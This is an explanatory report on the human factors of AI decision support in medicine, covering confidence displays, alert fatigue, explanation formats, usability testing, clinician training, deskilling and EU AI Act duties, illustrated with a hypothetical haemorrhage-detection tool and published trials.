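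An LLM's answer often comes without a confidence figure, so readers judge its certainty from its tone. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI giving wrong answers that sound certain. One of them, a consultant surgeon, said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually detectable, for example from uncertainty in the doctor's voice, and that junior staff may not feel able to question an AI that sounds sure. Developers can have the model state its confidence as a percentage, but the percentage means little until someone has compared it with how often the answers are right.

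### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many irrelevant ones. Most of the evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and describe poor acceptance, often linked to alert fatigue, as limiting the alerts' clinical effectiveness. HarmoniMD, which sells hospital software, cites a 2025 analysis of an academic medical centre where the software issued 196,225 alerts in one year, or almost 540 a day. Clinicians overrode 93.5% of them, including 98.9% of those about drug allergies.

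These figures show that the alerts rarely changed a decision, but they don't measure how many of the overrides were mistakes. In the haemorrhage example, a perfect radiologist would dismiss all 950 false flags and no others, which is an override rate of 68%. A radiologist who dismissed 68% of flags at random would have the same override rate and miss about 305 flagged bleeds. The hospital should therefore track what share of correct flags its radiologists dismiss, and whether that share rises over time. In the earlier calculations, a rise from 1% to 2% was enough to cancel the benefit of a more sensitive threshold.

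One common remedy is to reserve the most prominent alerts for the most probable findings. The hospital could show a red mark for the 500 upper-group flags, four in five of which are correct, and a small grey mark for the other 900. But radiologists may then treat a grey mark as no flag at all. If they caught only 84% of the 50 bleeds in the grey group, as careful radiologists do with unflagged bleeds, they would miss 8. They would miss another 4 of the 400 bleeds in the upper group, at a miss rate of 1%, for a total of 12 out of 450, or 2.7%. Splitting the flags therefore helps only if radiologists who see a single kind of flag have become tired enough to miss more than 2.7% of flagged bleeds.

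### A traffic light for advice from a language model

An interface can also use *nudges* to try to direct attention to the cases that need it. A nudge is a display feature that steers people towards a choice without removing their other options. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) argues for building nudges into clinical AI so that users reflect on its advice, for instance by asking them brief questions before they accept it. Such questions resemble cognitive forcing, but a nudge can also be a signal that the user is free to ignore.

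Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal in a randomised trial of 72 physicians, reported in the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had training in using AI. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether wrong LLM advice worsens the diagnoses of physicians with such training.

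The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each case. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the light was to work:

1. Three LLMs from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation. One of the three is GPT-5.1, the model that also gave the advice.
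2. The light is red if their mean confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets.
3. It is orange if the mean is above that level but below 100%.
4. It is green only if the mean is 100%, and the usual safety warnings stay on the screen.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Qazi and colleagues report in their abstract that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter in practice. The difference also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors. The trial cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light, because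 the same physicians saw both.

The test may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. Another model can often detect a flaw inserted into an otherwise sound answer, but it is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made itself. If a patient's notes omit an allergy, all three models rate the advice from the same incomplete notes, and all three may give a dangerous prescription a full confidence rating, which would turn the light green.

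A simple calculation shows when false reassurance would outweigh the benefit. Suppose an LLM gives 100 wrong recommendations a year and physicians without a light catch half of them. With a red or orange light, they catch 80% of the errors, but with a green one they relax and catch only 10%. If *g* is the share of wrong recommendations that carry a green light, then:

uncaught errors = 100 × (0.2 × (1 − *g*) + 0.9 × *g*) = 20 + 70*g*

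If a fifth of the errors get a green light, 34 go uncaught, compared with 50 without the light. The benefit disappears once that share (*g*) reaches about 43%. Even below that level, when an error gets a green light, the patient is worse off than with no light, because the light gives the physician a reason to stop checking.

The strict rule for green keeps *g* low, but it may also give most good advice an orange light. Physicians would then see orange nearly all day and learn to ignore it. The rule for red compares the models' stated confidence with a measured accuracy, so models that routinely overstate their confidence would rarely turn the light red. Before using such a light, a hospital should run it on past cases with known outcomes and count how many wrong recommendations come out green.

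### Whether explanations help

Many designers try to make advice easier to check by adding an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to receive one of three forms of AI advice or no AI support. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and one or two images. The advice, generated by an early 2024 version of GPT-4, was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

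| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | 75% | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
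| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist answered with the first item.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors are trained to consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of other diagnoses. They cite earlier research in which people overlooked what was missing from a diagram of possible faults. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so they seem not to have noticed the difference in quality.

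Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning succeeded because it helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They did better than the single-diagnosis group mostly because they followed correct advice more often and because the advice they received was slightly better.

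The 12.2 points are also harder to interpret because the advice differed in quality between formats. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two formats. But they found no significant effect of the reasoning when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this restriction excludes the cases in which support made the most difference. The reasoning group had only four wrong diagnoses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well reasoning protects against errors.

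The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, that tested protection against errors more directly. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. An AI model rated each possibility, and half of the participants also saw a *heatmap* highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model.

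With a reasonably accurate model, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 points with it. The clinicians also saw models deliberately trained to be biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover.

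The two results seem to conflict, perhaps partly because the studies used different kinds of explanation. A heatmap shows which region influenced the model's output but not why, so the clinician has to guess why a highlighted bone should matter. A radiologist can check a written step such as "the lesion is brighter than the surrounding tissue" against the image. The participants also differed. Radiologists read scans as their job, while the clinicians in the Michigan experiment usually rely on someone else to read them, which makes it harder for them to recognise a nonsensical heatmap.

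But the results conflict less than they appear to. The 12.2-point figure is an average over all 20 cases, and the advice was correct in most of them. The 11.3-point loss comes only from biased models. When the advice was mostly good, results were better with explanations in both experiments. When it was wrong, neither experiment showed that explanations protected clinicians better than the answer alone did. Both experiments therefore support using explanations to help clinicians accept good advice, but not relying on them as a safeguard against wrong advice.

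Other evidence on heatmaps is also modest. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans, and AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

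Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite the argument that explanations produced after the fact are "fool's gold", because they may not reflect how the model reached its answer and only make users feel that they understand it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out whether a model relies on surgical ink or a patient's age, but it matters less to a radiologist checking a claim about the scan. If the explanation places a bleed in the left frontal lobe, the radiologist can look there, however the model arrived at that claim. Explanations are therefore most useful when they make specific claims that the user can verify quickly, since a fluent argument that nobody has time to check may only make the advice more persuasive.

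### How a maker tests the interface

Because people can prefer a display that serves them badly, a maker needs to watch them use it. Two documents set out how. IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for designing usable medical devices, and the Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists it among the standards that the FDA recognises. The FDA's own guidance on human factors, which it reissued in August 2026, describes a similar process. For the haemorrhage tool, the maker would go through it in this order:

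1. *Describe the use.* The maker takes the statement of intended use and adds the working conditions, such as a dark reading room and frequent phone calls.
2. *Identify the critical tasks.* The FDA uses this term for tasks that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or leaves them out, and it counts compromised medical care as harm. Examples are searching an unflagged scan, matching a flag to the right patient and noticing that the tool has not run. IEC 62366-1 starts from *hazard-related use scenarios*, which are the sequences of events that could lead from such a task to harm.
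3. *Run formative tests.* A few users try sketches and early versions while changes are still cheap. If three out of six radiologists take a grey "not analysed" label for "no flag", the designer changes the label and tests it again.
4. *Run the final test.* Representative users perform every critical task with the finished interface under realistic conditions. IEC 62366-1 calls this the summative evaluation and the FDA calls it validation testing. The participants receive the same training as real users would, and nobody helps them.
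5. *Analyse each use error.* The testers record errors, near misses and difficulties, then ask the participants what they thought was happening. They trace each error to its cause and decide whether a change to the design could prevent it. If so, they make the change and test again. If not, they document the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

Testers cannot always tell from watching users whether they understand a tool's output. A radiologist who believes that "no flag" means "no bleed" may still behave correctly throughout the test, so testers also need to ask what a missing flag means. This is particularly important for AI devices, because using them consists largely of interpreting their output. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers interface design and validation testing. Henry and Forton (2026), human factors specialists at the consultancy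 Emergo by UL, describe its treatment of human factors as fairly extensive.

The fifth step matters most, because a count of errors alone does not point to a remedy. Suppose two participants report a scan as clear although the tool flagged it. One did not see the flag because another window covered it, and the other saw it but took it for a false alarm. Recording both errors as "user ignored flag" and adding a warning would fix neither, because the first calls for a different screen layout and the second may call for a calibrated probability or fewer false flags.

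A final test with the FDA's minimum of 15 people per user group usually finds common problems but often misses rarer ones. If one user in five would make a certain error, the chance that none of the 15 participants makes it is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 4%. If one user in twenty would make it, the chance is 46%. So even when no participant makes an error, the test doesn't show that the error is rare enough for a hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year.

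The test also has to include wrong outputs. A demonstration in which the tool is always right can show that users know how to operate it, but not that they will notice a bleed it has missed. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke criticise ordinary usability testing because it often consists of a few evaluators checking a screen against general design principles, which cannot reveal how far clinicians will rely on the tool in their own setting.

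After a software update, the maker must decide whether to repeat this testing. According to the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, the FDA allows the maker of a modified device to submit a written rationale instead of a new validation test if the maker has objective evidence that existing risk controls still work. That is sensible for a small visual change such as a new font. But an unchanged interface is poor evidence that users will behave as they did before. An update to the haemorrhage model could double the number of false flags without changing anything else on the screen, and radiologists might then start to dismiss flags.

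### Risks that ordinary usability testing can miss

*Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) is a guide for manufacturers and evaluators that addresses this gap. It draws on existing standards, regulatory guidance, research on AI in healthcare and discussions with experts. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists the seven risks that the paper identifies. The examples and the last column below apply these risks to the haemorrhage tool.

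| Risk | In the haemorrhage example | Could a single test session reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A radiologist reads a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance of a bleed | Yes, if testers ask what the score means |
| Miscalibrated trust | After many false flags, a radiologist dismisses a correct one | Only in part, because trust changes over months |
| Automation bias | A radiologist withdraws a correct finding because the tool did not flag it | Yes, if the session includes wrong outputs |
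| Deskilling | Radiologists miss more bleeds during an outage than they did before the hospital bought the tool | No |
| Technostress, or strain from using technology | Extra windows and alerts exhaust the night shift | Only in part |
| Indication creep, or use beyond the original purpose | An emergency doctor discharges a patient because the scan has no flag | Rarely, because it develops in daily work |
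| Errors after updates or in different operating modes | Radiologists do not realise that an update has changed the threshold | Yes, if the maker tests again after the update |

Several of these risks develop only after people have worked with the tool for some time. The guide therefore recommends that makers monitor devices on the market for misuse and overreliance, and tell users openly about changes to the system. It also recommends that before release, makers define the users and the setting, divide tasks clearly between people and the device, present results in an easily understood form, and provide training and a safe fallback.

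Reducing one risk can also increase another. A warning that reduces automation bias puts another message on the screen, which adds to technostress and alert fatigue. The guide's recommendations are general enough to apply to many devices, so they do not specify how many warnings the staff of a particular reading room can handle. Mathias and colleagues plan to test the recommendations on actual devices, and until then there is no direct evidence that following the guide makes a device safer.

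## Training the people who will use the tool

The haemorrhage tool's display can show radiologists that about a third of its flags are correct, but not which kinds of bleed it tends to miss or how to work through the queue during an outage. Training has to cover these once the hospital has solved the problems it can through design.

### What users need to learn

Radiologists need to know what the tool is for, how it typically fails and what its output means. They also need to practise catching its errors, overruling it, reporting faults and reading images without it. *Are the Pilots Onboard?*, an article on preparing radiologists for AI, emphasises how AI tools fail and how to detect their errors.

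Warnings about a tool's failures are most useful when they are specific. Radiologists who learn that a tool often misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, rather than just that it can make mistakes, know where to look again. A hospital can find such patterns in its own data. According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health, a health system in New York, runs new tools in the background for months before clinicians see them and uses the results to plan training. But radiologists given a list of known failures may check those places and look less carefully elsewhere, and a model update can suddenly make the list wrong.

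*AI literacy* is more general knowledge that applies to most AI tools, for example that models learn from data, can fail on unfamiliar patients and can sound certain when they are wrong. It helps a doctor ask sensible questions about a new product, and it may be all that a manager needs. But a radiologist can know all of this and still take "no flag" to mean "no bleed", so anyone who reads scans with the haemorrhage tool also needs training on that tool.

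### Why a lecture is not enough

Teaching users facts about a tool in a lecture does not address the main cause of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

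The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical work. But the tool was always right in the first ten cases, as it would be in a sales demonstration, and a training session built only from such cases could make radiologists less careful than no session at all.

Practice therefore has to include *seeded errors*, which are known wrong outputs placed among test cases to see whether the user catches them. In some of these, the AI should miss a finding. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images less thoroughly.

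Radiologists learn this poorly from daily work. Suppose ten radiologists share the invented hospital's 10,000 scans. Each reads about five scans with unflagged bleeds a year, finds about four of the bleeds and may never hear about the fifth. In a practice session, the same radiologist can read six such scans in two hours and learn the right answer each time.

The hospital's own records can supply training cases. The American College of Radiology's *AI-Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education* recommends using AI errors as teaching material, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests teaching from cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. Disagreements leave out the bleeds that both missed. Those are found only through later scans or when a patient returns, so someone has to collect them deliberately.

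Vanderbilt University Medical Center trains clinicians in simulations that closely resemble the clinical setting, but Colin Walsh, a professor of biomedical informatics there, told TechTarget that they cannot fully replace it. Clinicians in a simulation have set aside an hour, know why they are there and are not interrupted by pagers. A session to prepare radiologists for the night shift should therefore include interruptions and a growing queue.

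### A curriculum for the haemorrhage tool

The course below takes four hours. The times and case numbers are invented.

| Part | What the radiologist does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Sorts 12 scan requests into those the tool may handle and those it may not | 20 minutes |
| Failure patterns | Studies misses and false flags from the hospital's own scans, grouped by type | 30 minutes |
| Output | Explains what "flag", "no flag" and "not analysed" mean, and estimates how many of 100 flags are correct | 20 minutes |
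| Practice with feedback | Reads 40 scans under the protocol, including 6 unflagged bleeds and 6 false flags | 2 hours |
| Overriding and reporting | Settles a disputed scan, uses the emergency override and files a fault report | 20 minutes |
| Outage | Works through an unsorted queue while the phone keeps ringing | 30 minutes |

The practice set contains far more errors than ordinary work does. In the invented hospital, the tool leaves a bleed unflagged on one scan in 200, so fewer than one in five random sets of 40 would include such a scan. The drawback is that radiologists may leave the session expecting the tool to fail constantly and start to dismiss correct flags. The trainer should tell them the real error rates. Feedback after each scan should cover correct outputs they rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted.

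Training ten radiologists takes 40 hours away from reading scans. Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, name staff shortages as a limit on training. The possible benefit is large by comparison. In the earlier calculation for radiologists who see the flags from the start, raising the catch rate from 65% to 75% would reduce missed bleeds from 22 to 17 a year. It is not known whether four hours of training each can raise the catch rate that much.

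When a feature undergoes a small change after the course, Mayo Clinic gives its clinicians minute-long videos from colleagues, an approach that is easy to copy. Mayo also reviews a tool 90 days after launch, looking at repeat use, support requests and clinicians' comments. These measures show whether people use the tool and where they get stuck, but finding out whether users notice its errors takes a test with known answers.

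### Two trials with trained physicians

Before the traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in Pakistan with physicians trained to use LLMs. Both trials used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, and gave each physician 75 minutes for up to six written cases. The first was published in *Nature Health* as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and the second in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

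| | *Nature Health* trial | *NEJM AI* trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 58 | 44 |
| What differed between the groups | Access to GPT-4o, or conventional resources only | Errors in three of six GPT-4o recommendations, or in none |
| Mean diagnostic reasoning score | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 27.5 higher with GPT-4o (22.8 to 32.2) | 14.0 lower with errors (8.3 to 19.7) |

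The plan for the first trial, registered by Akhtar (2025) as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, included at least ten hours of training on using the model, writing prompts and evaluating its output. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, the physicians completed 20 hours, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The second trial also required 20 hours.

In the *Nature Health* trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians still did better than the model in 31% of cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. A clinician's check is most valuable in such cases, and a training course could use them as examples.

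The *NEJM AI* trial is the more worrying one for anyone who relies on training. All the physicians had learned to evaluate the model's output critically, and consulting it was voluntary, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. If it affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably greater. The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct also fell, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

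### What the training itself adds

Every participant in both trials had completed the training, so neither trial measures its effect. In the first, trained physicians did better with GPT-4o than without it. In the second, trained physicians still lost 14 points when given wrong advice, but untrained physicians might have lost the same amount or more.

The trial by Goh and colleagues is at best a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Its physicians had no such course and gained little from GPT-4. Those who used it scored two points higher than the unaided group, whereas the model alone scored 16 points higher, according to Toma and Yusupov. The physicians therefore achieved about an eighth of the available gain, compared with roughly 70% in the *Nature Health* trial.

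Training may explain some of that contrast, but the trials also used different models, and the physicians worked in different environments. The unaided group scored 74% in the earlier trial and 43% in the later one, and physicians who are struggling with a case have more reason to follow the model. Physicians could also have achieved the whole gain by copying every answer, without learning to judge any of them.

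*The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* is a proof-of-concept randomised trial of training for a tool that predicts whether removing deep decay will expose the pulp of a tooth. It cites earlier work in which the tool barely improved its users' performance, from 0.59 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool alone scored 0.71, so users would have done better by always following it. Training that consisted mainly of warnings might have lowered their scores. Good training has to help users accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice.

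*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment from outside medicine that compared people with and without a description of the AI's typical failures, and measured error detection and appropriate reliance. A hospital could adapt this design by dividing radiologists into four groups, two trained and two untrained. In each pair, one group would see only correct outputs and the other a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. If incorrect outputs lowered untrained radiologists' scores by 20 points and trained radiologists' scores by 12, training would have prevented 8 points of the loss. The hospital could offer the course to the untrained groups afterwards.

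### Losing the ability to work without the tool

*Deskilling* is the loss of a user's unaided skill after working with a tool for some time. It differs from automation bias, which affects decisions made while the tool is in use. A deskilled radiologist performs worse when the tool is off, so the harm appears during an outage or after the radiologist moves to a hospital without one.

The best-known clinical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done *without* AI before and after several centres introduced it in routine practice. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI and 22.4% of 648 afterwards,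 a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in a statistical model that also included patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist, so the drop was not a case of beginners failing to learn. They added that it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and took this as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior".

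The design cannot support such a firm conclusion. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so other changes over the same period, such as in workload or the kinds of patients examined, could have contributed to the result. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, calling it hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

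In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation of the data rather than the data themselves. They distinguish deskilling from what they call skill reallocation, in which a doctor who can leave the search for growths to the AI may spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the original study measured neither of those other tasks, and the patients examined without AI still needed doctors who could find growths themselves.

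The reply also raises a problem for trials of AI. If doctors in the control group have lost skill through using AI at other times, they will perform worse unaided than they once did, and the AI will appear more beneficial than it is. A hospital that compares the haemorrhage tool with its radiologists' unaided reading should therefore measure their unaided performance before introducing the tool.

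Other studies suggest the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a prospective study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a reassuring signal. Like the earlier study, that one was observational, so it does not overturn the earlier result. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) examines learning a skill rather than keeping one. In its cancer diagnosis experiment, participants who had AI help only while learning were 71.0% accurate without it afterwards, compared with 67.8% for those who never had AI.

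*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult, which checked clinicians' work and gave a red alert for serious problems. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45 to 50% among those who did not see them. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. However, the study used the tool's own assessments to identify mistakes, and it did not test whether the improvement lasted once the tool was switched off.

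Whether clinicians make their own judgement before or after they see the AI's output may explain part of the disagreement. AI Consult assessed decisions that clinicians had already made, so each alert gave them feedback on their own judgement. An AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy can point one out before the doctor has found it, so the doctor gets less practice at finding them. If this explanation is right, the haemorrhage protocol should help to preserve skill, because radiologists search every scan before they see the flag. No study has yet compared how the two orders affect skill over several years.

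### Keeping unaided skill

van de Sande and colleagues propose regular "AI-off" practice, either in simulation or during periods of routine work with the tool disabled. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees in particular, along with structured tests of competence. Trainees may otherwise never develop the systematic search that experienced doctors are at risk of losing.

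Practice without the tool puts real patients at risk. In the earlier figures, careful radiologists miss 20 bleeds a year without the tool and 12.5 with it, so switching it off for a tenth of scans would add 0.75 missed bleeds a year, or about one every 16 months. Urgent scans in that tenth would also no longer move to the front of the queue. These periods would also be a poor test of skill, because a tenth of the scans contains only 50 bleeds. Careful radiologists miss two of those on average, and four misses could easily be chance.

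Simulation avoids both problems, because the cases can include as many bleeds as the hospital wants and no patient is waiting. The invented hospital could require a half-hour refresher every three months, with unaided reading, new examples of the tool's errors and an outage exercise. The protocol's first reading would provide the daily minimum of unaided practice at no extra risk, if radiologists take it seriously. How much practice is enough is unknown, and the letters contain no proposed figure. The hospital should therefore start with a three-month interval and shorten it if unaided results decline.

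### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives the *deployer* two separate duties related to user training. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, which here is the hospital.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, including an LLM that drafts notes. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but the *Digital Omnibus*, a law amending the Act, weakened it from 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

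The measures must still take account of people's knowledge and training, the setting and the patients. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the duty as an obligation of means, which requires a hospital to make an effort but not to achieve a set result. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller enterprises in particular.

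Article 26 is stricter and applies only to high-risk systems. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Schönfelder and colleagues explain that AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk if they are in class IIa, the second-lowest of the EU's main risk classes for devices, or above. The Omnibus postponed Article 26 but left its text unchanged. It will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

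Even then, many tools may be exempt from the duty for a while. Under the transitional rules adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission relax some of the Act's requirements, but not those in Article 26, where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

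A general lecture on AI might satisfy Article 4, but it would hardly give a radiologist the competence that Article 26 will require for overseeing the haemorrhage tool. An unflagged bleed is just as dangerous before the law applies, so the hospital has good reason to start tool-specific training before 2028.

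## Testing whether users can use the tool safely

A certificate from the four-hour course shows that a radiologist attended, but not whether they will find a bleed that the haemorrhage tool has left unflagged. Researchers were slow to study this. In *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* (2022), Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues searched for US studies of the skills clinicians need to work with AI and found 3,476 records. Only four measured any aspect of clinicians' competence with a tool, and only one of those mentioned training.

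Users' own impressions can't replace a test either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds, but not whether it improved their answers.

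### What to measure

A test of users needs to measure how accurate they are without the tool, how many of its errors they catch, and how often they reject its correct advice.

The catch rate alone is easy to inflate. A radiologist who contradicts every output, reporting a bleed on each unflagged scan and none on each flagged one, catches all the tool's errors. On the invented hospital's 10,000 scans, this radiologist would also overrule 9,000 correct outputs, including 450 real bleeds that would be reported as clear.

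The table shows four hypothetical radiologists. The last column counts only correct flags on bleeds that the radiologist missed at first, because those are the flags that can change a report. A radiologist who ignored the tool completely would still see and report 438 of the 450 flagged bleeds.

| Radiologist | Unflagged bleeds found without the tool | Unflagged bleeds found with the tool (catch rate) | Correct flags rejected, for bleeds missed at first |
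|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 84% | 38% |
| B | 84% | 55% | 38% |
| C | 55% | 55% | 38% |
| D | 84% | 84% | 95% |

A matches the careful radiologists in the earlier calculations. B and C have the same catch rate and can be told apart only by their unaided figures. B can find these bleeds but searches less carefully when the tool is on, while C has trouble reading head CTs even without the tool.

D catches as many errors as A but hardly ever accepts the tool's corrections. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*, the opposite of automation bias. D is no danger to patients, but if everyone worked like D, the hospital would get almost no benefit from the tool.

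### Whether seniority can replace a test

The simplest alternative to testing is to trust experienced staff. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is relevant to this option because its experiment with simulated AI suggestions compared mammogram readers at three levels of experience.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
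|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners but still got most of the mammograms wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quotes Dratsch as surprised that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced readers. Beginners were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a finding was, which in practice could lead to needless biopsies.

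These figures compare how radiologists did with right and wrong advice, without showing how they would have done with no advice. The drop therefore combines the help of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one. The problem is not unique to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

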